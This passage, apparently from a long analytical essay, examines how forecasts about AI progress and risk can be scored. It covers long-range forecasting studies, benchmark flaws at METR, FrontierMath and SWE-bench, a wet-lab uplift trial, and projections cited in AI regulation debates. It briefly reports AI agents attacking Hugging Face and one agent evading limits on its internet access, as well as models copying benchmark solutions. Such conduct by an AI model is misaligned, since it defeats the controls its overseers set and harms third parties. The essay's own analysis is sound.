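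Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can raise the estimates further. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent, the best forecast under a proper scoring rule is the average, about 5 per cent. A reader could easily mistake that for a confident estimate of a substantial risk.

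### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities to such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a similar argument in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, noting that protecting institutions against every extreme risk would be extremely expensive. Governments have to set priorities, which requires at least a rough estimate of how likely each risk is.

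A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that uncertainty also applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, and nobody can check it against a track record. They recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether such policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

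Another commenter asked how much prevention people assume when they give a probability of AI catastrophe. For an asteroid, forecasters can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two people might both say 5 per cent, one assuming strong regulation and the other assuming none. Their numbers are closer to scenario projections with different, unstated assumptions than to forecasts of the same thing.

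The case against treating these forecasts as measurements is strong, but that doesn't mean governments should ignore them. A record of the forecasts can be useful even if nobody can tell how accurate they are. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger argues that such a record shows how people's beliefs about the risks change over time.

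### Does forecasting skill last for decades?

Short-term scores would be a reason to trust forecasters' long-term warnings if people who forecast well over a few years also did so over several decades, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old forecasts were often too vague to judge. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check, for example if a government agency has stopped measuring the quantity.

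*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few direct tests. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

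Specialists in nuclear proliferation had a better average Brier score (lower is better) than the other forecasters, at 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, also reports how well the forecasts separated countries that changed from those that didn't. The measure is the chance that a country that changed was given a higher probability than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For proliferation specialists it fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, and for the other forecasters from 0.93 to 0.89. For border changes it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

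One commentator, Treisman, suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious. A country needs certain means and motives to build a nuclear weapon, whereas borders change for many different reasons. This would explain the results, but applying it to AI requires first knowing whether AI catastrophe is more like nuclear proliferation or border change.

The study was small. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The researchers also chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, where 5 to 25 per cent of cases changed over 25 years. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of the answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a risk of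 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

The 1997 group was also asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to catastrophe. The table gives the average answers.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists, who had put the risk at 11 per cent, scored better than the others, who had put it at 18 per cent. But that outcome was only 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' forecast as under the others'. If a nuclear war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse.

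The two groups' 50-year forecasts are almost equal, so Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the specialists' better record can't reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047. The specialists gave a lower chance of war by 2022 than the other forecasters did, but their averages imply a higher chance in the remaining 25 years. They put 18 of their 29 percentage points after 2022, so the chance they imply of nuclear war by 2047, given none before 2022, is 0.18/0.89, or about 20 per cent. The same calculation for the other forecasters gives about 15 per cent.

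Forecasting skill can therefore last for decades on at least one subject, but it doesn't automatically carry over to another. The Persuasion Tournament also suggests this, since forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

### Early warning signs

Karger and colleagues suggest breaking a distant catastrophe into earlier events that people can check. Forecasters draw a *conditional tree*, whose branches are possible early events. For each event, they estimate how likely it is, and how likely catastrophe is if it happens and if it doesn't. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the method by asking experts to produce trees about AI risk.

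An example tree in the 2022 proposal begins with a 50 per cent chance that AI scores above 70 per cent on a set of programming problems by 2030. The next event is annual world economic growth above 15 per cent by 2045. The last column gives the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Programming score by 2030 | Growth by 2045 | Chance of that growth | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
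| Above 70% | Above 15% | 45% | 20% |
| Above 70% | Below 15% | 55% | 8% |
| Below 70% | Above 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Below 70% | Below 15% | 90% | 1% |

With a high programming score, the risk is 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 8 = 13.4 per cent. With a low score, it is 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.4 per cent. The overall risk today is the average of the two, 7.4 per cent. A forecaster who accepts these figures has committed in advance to nearly doubling the estimate if AI gets a high score, and to cutting it by about four fifths if AI gets a low one.

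In 2030 an evaluator could score the 50 per cent forecast and check whether the forecaster had kept to the commitment. This would expose people who raise their estimate whatever happens, but it would not show that 13.4 per cent was right, because the connection between programming skill and catastrophe would still be untested.

The proposal includes a measure of how useful an early event A is for learning about a catastrophe X:

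evidence ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average spread).

The means are taken across forecasters, the spread is the standard deviation of their answers within each branch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is high if forecasters agree that the event would change the risk a lot. It is near zero for an irrelevant event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series. But the ratio measures only what forecasters believe, so a useless warning sign can have a very high ratio if they all share a mistaken theory.

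Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of earlier milestones, on benchmarks and in the economy, because skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. They warn that forecasters often make a question easy to judge by making it less relevant. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

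### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues also propose *reciprocal scoring*. Organisers randomly split forecasters with good records into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even for a question about 2100. They can't communicate, so in theory each team's best strategy is to work out the answer carefully and expect the other team to do the same.

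The method has worked on questions where researchers could compare it with ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some real cases, including predictions of the effects of COVID-19 policies. Its advocates expect forecasters to try harder under it, because they may be careless when they have to wait decades for a result.

Reciprocal scoring measures how well forecasters predict each other's forecasts. If two teams both estimate a 3 per cent risk of extinction and each expects the other to say 3 per cent, both score perfectly, whether the true risk is 0.01 per cent or 30 per cent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree because they share a misconception.

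Narayanan and Kapoor raise two more objections. Extra effort improves a forecast only if there is useful evidence to find, and they think there is little on AI extinction. Forecasters can also now look up the medians from the 2022 tournament and expect other teams to stay close to them. Estimates might then converge over the years without anyone learning anything new. Organisers could make this less likely by also asking about a few outcomes that resolve soon, and checking whether the teams that predict each other best also predict events best.

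### A test of forecasts about biology

Some claims about the use of AI can be tested directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

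The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Experts and superforecasters had predicted the success rates, and the researchers had made their own assumptions when planning the trial's size.

| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.15 |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI. If the true success rate with AI had been the forecast 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet group was closer. If the true rate had been the forecast 12 per cent, the chance of five or fewer successes would have been about 9 per cent.

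The trial is much weaker evidence on whether forecasters were wrong about the benefit of AI relative to the internet. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted 2.25. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. The forecast implied that AI would multiply the odds by about 2.7, so the trial had more than a one-in-four chance of missing an effect of that size.

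Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. They also got further through the procedures. A statistical model of all the tasks combined, fitted after the trial, estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose the model after seeing that few people had finished.

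Anyone who inferred a large benefit from benchmarks would have been wrong. The models scored well on biology tests, but participants struggled to get correct answers from them, especially when choosing DNA fragments and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result applies to novices using models that are now more than a year old. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The trial did not measure how many people would attempt an attack, or what would happen if they did.

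In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimated likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the wet-lab trial's results. They also predicted that this likelihood would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Researchers can test for that effect on novices by repeating the trial, but checking whether the likelihood then doubles is as hard as checking any other claim about a rare event.

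Superforecasters predicted the trial more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did, which is a reason to give their views more weight on the next trial of this kind. It is only weak evidence about who is right on outbreaks, because a single trial tests one judgement about novices in a laboratory. The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's answers, but that doesn't necessarily mean the estimates became more accurate.

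### Elections and cyber attacks

Evaluators also need to separate election warnings into claims about use and claims about harm. Someone might have predicted before the 2024 elections that campaigns would face many deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Evaluators can test that by counting them. A prediction that deepfakes would change the result is much harder to test, because evaluators have to estimate how people would have voted without them. Finding many deepfakes wouldn't confirm this second prediction, though finding few would weaken it. Even then, one well-timed recording could matter in a close race.

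Even the number of fakes counted depends on who is counting. Fact-checkers mostly find material that spreads in public, and may never learn of a faked phone call to a single voter. Forecasters therefore need to name the database they will use and say whether it includes obvious satire.

The 2025 survey's question about OpenAI's cybersecurity rating was easy to resolve, but the rating describes what the models can do, not how much damage anyone has done with them in cyber attacks.

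Forecasts of damage need a baseline, since attacks caused losses before criminals had AI. Suppose annual losses are $10 billion and have been growing by 10 per cent a year, and a forecaster predicts that AI will push them to $15 billion next year. If they reach $13 billion, the forecast was too high, but losses still exceeded the trend by $2 billion. Critics and supporters of the forecast could each cite one of these facts, but neither fact shows how much of the excess AI caused, and attackers rarely explain which tools they used. A forecaster can avoid the dispute by predicting total losses whatever their cause, or by naming in advance who will decide whether an attack involved AI.

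## Where does forecasting AI differ from forecasting epidemics?

AI forecasts can be checked against far fewer outcomes than epidemic forecasts can, and the measures they refer to are more likely to change before the deadline. These differences limit what evaluators can conclude from scores, but most of them matter more for how to score AI projections than for whether to score them. The weakness of AI theory strengthens the case for scoring, because when a forecast has no trusted model behind it, readers have little besides the forecaster's record to judge it by.

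### Few outcomes

Cramer and colleagues scored 556,050 predictions of COVID-19 deaths against about 4,300 outcomes, which were weekly counts from 55 places over 79 weeks. By comparison, METR's log lists time horizons for about 20 models between March 2025 and May 2026. METR warns that this is not a complete record of the most capable models. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 the models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

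A rough formula shows how much this matters. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by d on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of s. An evaluator then needs about

n = (2s/d)²

independent questions before the difference stands out from luck. With d = 0.05 and s = 0.2, n is 64. At seven questions a year, as in the comparison of the 2025 AI survey with its results, that takes nine years.

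Outcomes are correlated in both fields. A national wave of infections raises deaths in many states at once, and one new AI model can raise the best score on several benchmarks. Scoring can still expose very large errors within a year or two, but it is a weak basis for ranking AI forecasters of similar skill.

### METR's correction and its 16-hour ceiling

Health authorities also revise their counts, as Poland's did when they added 22,000 old cases, but they are still trying to count the same thing. When evaluators replace the tasks in an AI test or change how they analyse the results, the new number may measure something slightly different.

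In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. According to METR, this raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55 per cent and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A one-year extrapolation gives 4.6-fold growth with the old doubling time and 6.9-fold growth with the new one, even though no model had changed.

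The March correction changed how METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves. METR explains that this made every curve slightly too shallow, so the estimated chance of success fell too slowly as tasks got longer. For the strongest models, the curve therefore crossed 50 per cent at too long a task. Aigazine reported that Claude Opus 4.6 first received a horizon of about 14.5 hours. Without the penalty, it was 11 hours and 59 minutes.

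METR published the first figure on 20 February and the correction on 3 March. A forecast that a model would reach 12 hours by the end of February would have counted as correct for eleven days, until the correction put the figure one minute short. If the forecaster had given this a 70 per cent chance, the correction would have worsened the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.49. It would have affected a forecast of the number of hours much less, because the outcome moved by only about a quarter of a doubling.

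Other reasonable choices of analysis matter more than the mistake did. The table gives METR's estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Pretending the model solved every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
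| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better performance counterintuitively lowers the horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the standard curve shallower, so removing them makes it steeper. METR stresses that the adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the rest were estimated.

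These choices could reverse a verdict about METR's trend. Starting from o3, a seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about 5 hours when Opus 4.6 appeared, and a four-month doubling time implied about 10 hours. The standard estimate supports the faster forecast, while the last row supports the slower one. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

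The upper limit on what METR can reliably measure causes a different problem. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and in May it declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Suppose two forecasters both gave a 90 per cent chance that a model would exceed 16 hours by the end of the year, but one's median forecast was 20 hours and the other's was 60. If a model exceeds 16 hours, both get a Brier score of 0.01, and nobody can tell which median was closer. Adding longer tasks would help only if the new scale agreed with the old one, which METR could check by testing the same models on both.

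### FrontierMath's faulty problems

Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that forecasters in the 2025 survey had predicted almost perfectly. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

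The corrected version of FrontierMath appeared on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7.

The survey's median forecast was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent on the uncorrected problems. The forecast was very close to the published score but probably underestimated how well models do mathematics, because some of the problems were faulty. If no model could solve a faulty problem, a score of 40.7 per cent on the whole set would mean about 70 per cent on the sound problems. The real figure is probably lower, because models sometimes earned the point on a faulty problem. In one published example, several models had solved the problem as misprinted.

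A vendor's blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35 per cent to 72.5 per cent with the correction. That rise seems slightly too large to come from the correction alone. If GPT-5.5 kept its roughly 17 right answers from the old set's 48 private problems and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 out of 41, or 71 per cent. Some of the rise may come from different settings or from chance. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores on the corrected set of about 75 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 88 per cent for Claude Fable 5. At 88 per cent, only about five private problems remain unsolved, so this measure too is close to its ceiling.

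Test settings can change a score even when the problems stay the same. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could use per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that only a selection of recent, strong models were rerun. A forecaster who had extrapolated from earlier scores could not have known about the new limit. Network errors also affected 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems when Grok 4 was tested, and Epoch AI generally counted such failures as wrong answers.

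Evaluators have to decide whether a forecast refers to the test as it stood when the forecast was made or to the latest, corrected version. Using the old version is fairer to forecasters, who based their estimates on it, but the corrected version gives policymakers a better idea of what models can do. An evaluator can report both scores only if someone runs the same models on both versions.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

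Flaws in SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults, may have made good forecasts look too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for repairs that the model had not been asked to make.

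If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, below both the 85 per cent that *AI 2027* had predicted by mid-2025 and the 2025 survey's median of 88 per cent for the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo called the actual progress "surprisingly slow".

Models could exceed this ceiling, however, because they had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It also got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reproduce original fixes or exact details of problem descriptions. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 per cent, or about 404 problems. If the model solved none of the flawed problems, it solved 97 per cent of the other 418, but if it solved 31 flawed ones, it solved 89 per cent of the others.

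Both figures are above the survey's forecast of 88 per cent, which Epoch AI had found to be seven points too high. But models may have solved some of the valid problems from memory, which would inflate both figures, so nobody can say how accurate the forecast would have been on a clean test. The original miss should stay on the record with a note about the test's flaws, because forecasters could otherwise excuse any miss by finding fault with the test.

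OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A forecaster who followed OpenAI's advice would have lost two measures within a year.

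Even a sound automated test can differ from the judgement of people who use the software. METR (2026) compared SWE-bench scores with open-source maintainers' decisions on whether to accept the fixes. Maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written reference fixes, so METR expressed each result as a share of the human fixes' result. On that basis, AI fixes did about 24 percentage points worse with maintainers than with the automated tests. Their acceptance rate also seemed to be rising more slowly than their test scores, though METR considers that evidence weaker. An accurate forecast of benchmark scores can therefore lead to an overestimate of useful work.

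### Trends in place of transmission models

In epidemic models, waves end because infected people usually gain some immunity, which leaves the virus fewer people to infect. A fitted AI trend has no such mechanism. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small differences in the early data would give very different ceilings. This is sensible, but an exponential curve gives no estimate of when growth will slow.

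Theory did not guarantee good epidemic forecasts, and a group of machine-learning models beat the American hub's ensemble on most measures. Still, a reader can examine a transmission model's assumptions about immunity or contact between people. A fitted trend offers less to examine, so the reader has to rely more on its past accuracy. But accuracy during years of steady growth is little evidence that the forecaster would notice when that growth ends.

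AI forecasters also seem to have fewer independent sources for their estimates. The American hub screened an average of 41 models a week in 2021. Surveys of AI forecasters can have hundreds of respondents, but many of them have probably looked at the same METR chart. If each forecast has an error variance of v and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

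v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging 400 forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by only 20 per cent, while averaging four whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 cuts it by 60 per cent. Forecasters who all rely on one chart share any error in it, so an ensemble of AI forecasts would benefit more from a few different methods than from more people using the same one.

### Companies hold much of the data

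The American hub published every forecast and scored it against public counts. AI companies decide when to release a model and who may test it, and sometimes they own the test. OpenAI, for example, commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and has both the problems and their solutions, except for a held-back set. Epoch AI may test any model on them but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers, so other researchers can't easily repeat its work.

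Companies also run tests in their own way. Epoch AI notes that its FrontierMath results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that SWE-bench scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its own supporting software in February 2026.

Forecasters therefore have to specify whose measurement counts. Company control also strengthens the case for recording predictions before the results are known, because a company that sees its results first can choose which predictions to publicise.

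### New variants and new training methods

A new variant can make an epidemic projection obsolete, as happened in half of the scenario hub's rounds, and a new training method could do the same to an AI trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a recent jump in the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate it at between 8 minutes and an hour for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model came close to the top of their test.

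Outsiders can't confirm from test scores whether an AI company has used a new training method. In an epidemic, laboratories sequence virus samples and can estimate each variant's share of infections. Those estimates let Howerton and colleagues set a clear point at which to stop scoring a scenario. AI evaluators have no comparable public data, and a company may use a new method for months before anyone else knows.

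Evaluators should include the periods after such breaks when they score unconditional forecasts, since forecasters are expected to allow for surprises. They can leave those periods out when they score scenario projections only if the author specified beforehand what would count as a break and how to detect it.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A *performative prediction* influences the outcome it predicts. Cramer and colleagues mention this "feedback loop" as one difficulty in forecasting a new epidemic. It matters least for deaths in the next week or two, because deaths lag infections, but over several months a warning gives people time to avoid infection.

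Let π(f) be the chance of an event after someone publishes a forecast of f. Suppose a harmful event has a 60 per cent chance if nobody warns of it, and stronger warnings prompt more action, so that

π(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f.

If a forecaster publishes a risk of 60 per cent and people's response cuts it to 30 per cent, the forecaster will tend to look alarmist, even though the risk would have been 60 per cent if nobody had acted. In this example, only a forecast of 40 per cent would match the risk that remains after people respond to it. Publishing 40 per cent would be better calibrated, but it would prompt less action and leave the risk higher.

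Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Suppose that publishing a forecast f makes the probability of the event π(f) = 0.2 + 0.6f. Only a forecast of 50 per cent then equals the probability it produces, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecast of 100 per cent raises the probability to 80 per cent and improves the expected score to 0.20, so with influence this strong, a proper scoring rule rewards exaggeration.

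AI companies may be able to influence whether forecasts about their own products come true. A company that publishes a roadmap with a date for some capability can assign staff and computing power to meet it. If the company also decides what counts as success, it can lower the standard. Meeting the date would show that the company can carry out a plan, but would be weaker evidence that it can foresee what the rest of the industry will do. Outside forecasts may also influence outcomes if companies concentrate on the benchmarks that attract attention.

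Warnings about AI could work in the opposite direction, as may have happened when OpenAI paused training in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of its training of new models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. The immediate causes were incidents rather than forecasts. Earlier warnings about uncontrolled AI may have made OpenAI more willing to stop, but nobody can observe what it would have done without them.

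Evaluators can estimate how much a pause could have affected a capability forecast. If time horizons double every four months, delaying all progress by two weeks lowers the horizon on any later date by about 8 per cent, which is too little to explain a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two. A four-month halt would halve the horizon, so it could explain an error that large, provided no rival company took the lead in the meantime.

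Forecasts of harm from AI are harder to adjust for people's reactions to them than forecasts of harm from epidemics. During the pandemic, researchers could compare places that reacted to a warning with places that didn't, although those places also differed in other ways. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they watch one another, so a warning that changes one company's behaviour may also change the others'.

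## Should projections that justify AI regulation be registered and scored?

A public register of the projections used in debates over AI regulation would cost little compared with the rules being debated, and it would expose claims that nobody can test. Using the scores to decide whose advice to follow is harder to defend, because so few AI forecasts have resolved. Letting forecasts trigger rules automatically is even riskier. Legislators need not wait for scores before they act, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify a rule.

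### Projections already in use

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he refused to settle for "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems", a phrase he did not define. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he was already working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on an analysis of this kind. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis.

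An analysis of where AI is heading is a projection, and Newsom's message contained several more. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and that it might hold back innovation. He gave no date or probability for any of them.

Two years later, 22 researchers used projections to argue for regulation. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months. They ask governments to place auditors inside AI companies and to develop ways to constrain this acceleration, such as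 a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. The paper's most checkable claim is that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*.

The paper also includes a scenario projection in which, if nothing holds the process back, AI progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, so that a year's advances would take about five weeks, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). Dong (董), in the Chinese press report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, explains that this projection assumes full automation of AI research and depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each advance adds enough research capacity to make the next one come sooner. The paper's central estimates of r, based on historical data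 from three areas of AI research, range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the researchers themselves call an intelligence explosion far from certain. They say shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

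By December 2026 such claims were common in the debate over federal legislation. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the threat from automated AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI's future has a 1 in 4 chance of going "really, really badly". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause, and thezvi summarises his prediction as very rapid progress with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

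### The case for scoring

People who favour scoring forecasts argue that it makes forecasters say precisely what they mean. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes an American intelligence estimate from 1951 that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The officials responsible had all agreed to that wording without noticing that their estimates of the risk differed. When one of them asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

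Most of the claims above are no clearer.

| Claim | Probability | Deadline | Main obstacle to scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could automate months-long AI research projects (Chan and colleagues) | None | Mid-2028 | No rule for what counts as automating a project |
| AI's future goes "really, really badly" (Amodei) | 25% | None | No definition of the outcome |
| AI may take over (Christiano) | None | 6 to 12 months | A "potential" takeover that doesn't happen contradicts nothing |
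| Smaller models may be just as dangerous (Newsom) | None | None | No measure of danger |

Clark has been more specific on his own than in the paper he co-wrote. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a chance of "60%+" that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. A registered forecast of 60 per cent would get a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.16 if this happened and 0.36 if it didn't. At 80 per cent the scores would be 0.04 and 0.64. Because of the plus sign, he could claim to have meant 80 per cent if it happened and 60 per cent if it didn't. Someone would also have to decide whether a system "could plausibly" build its successor, since a company might never let one try.

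A second argument is that scores would help people decide which forecasters to trust. Legislators and readers already judge forecasters by reputation, often relying on praise from their admirers. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year account of how the United States could manage AI well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) recommends it partly by citing Daniel Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" between 2021 and 2025, and calls the team the best AI forecasters alive. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, discloses that he wrote some of the plan. A full record would also include Kokotajlo's misses and let readers compare him with forecasters who have less prominent supporters.

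Registration also makes it harder to rewrite a prediction once the outcome is known. Supporters of the September paper could defend it after almost any result. If AI is running long research projects by mid-2028, they can point to the extrapolation, and if it isn't, they can point to the word "tentative" and the list of obstacles. Nothing suggests that the researchers planned this, and their caveats are sensible, but readers can't tell whether "tentative" meant a 20 or a 70 per cent chance. Even careful forecasters need a public record of their predictions. Outsiders could see that the AI Futures Project had changed its list of graded predictions only because it had published both versions.

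### The case against

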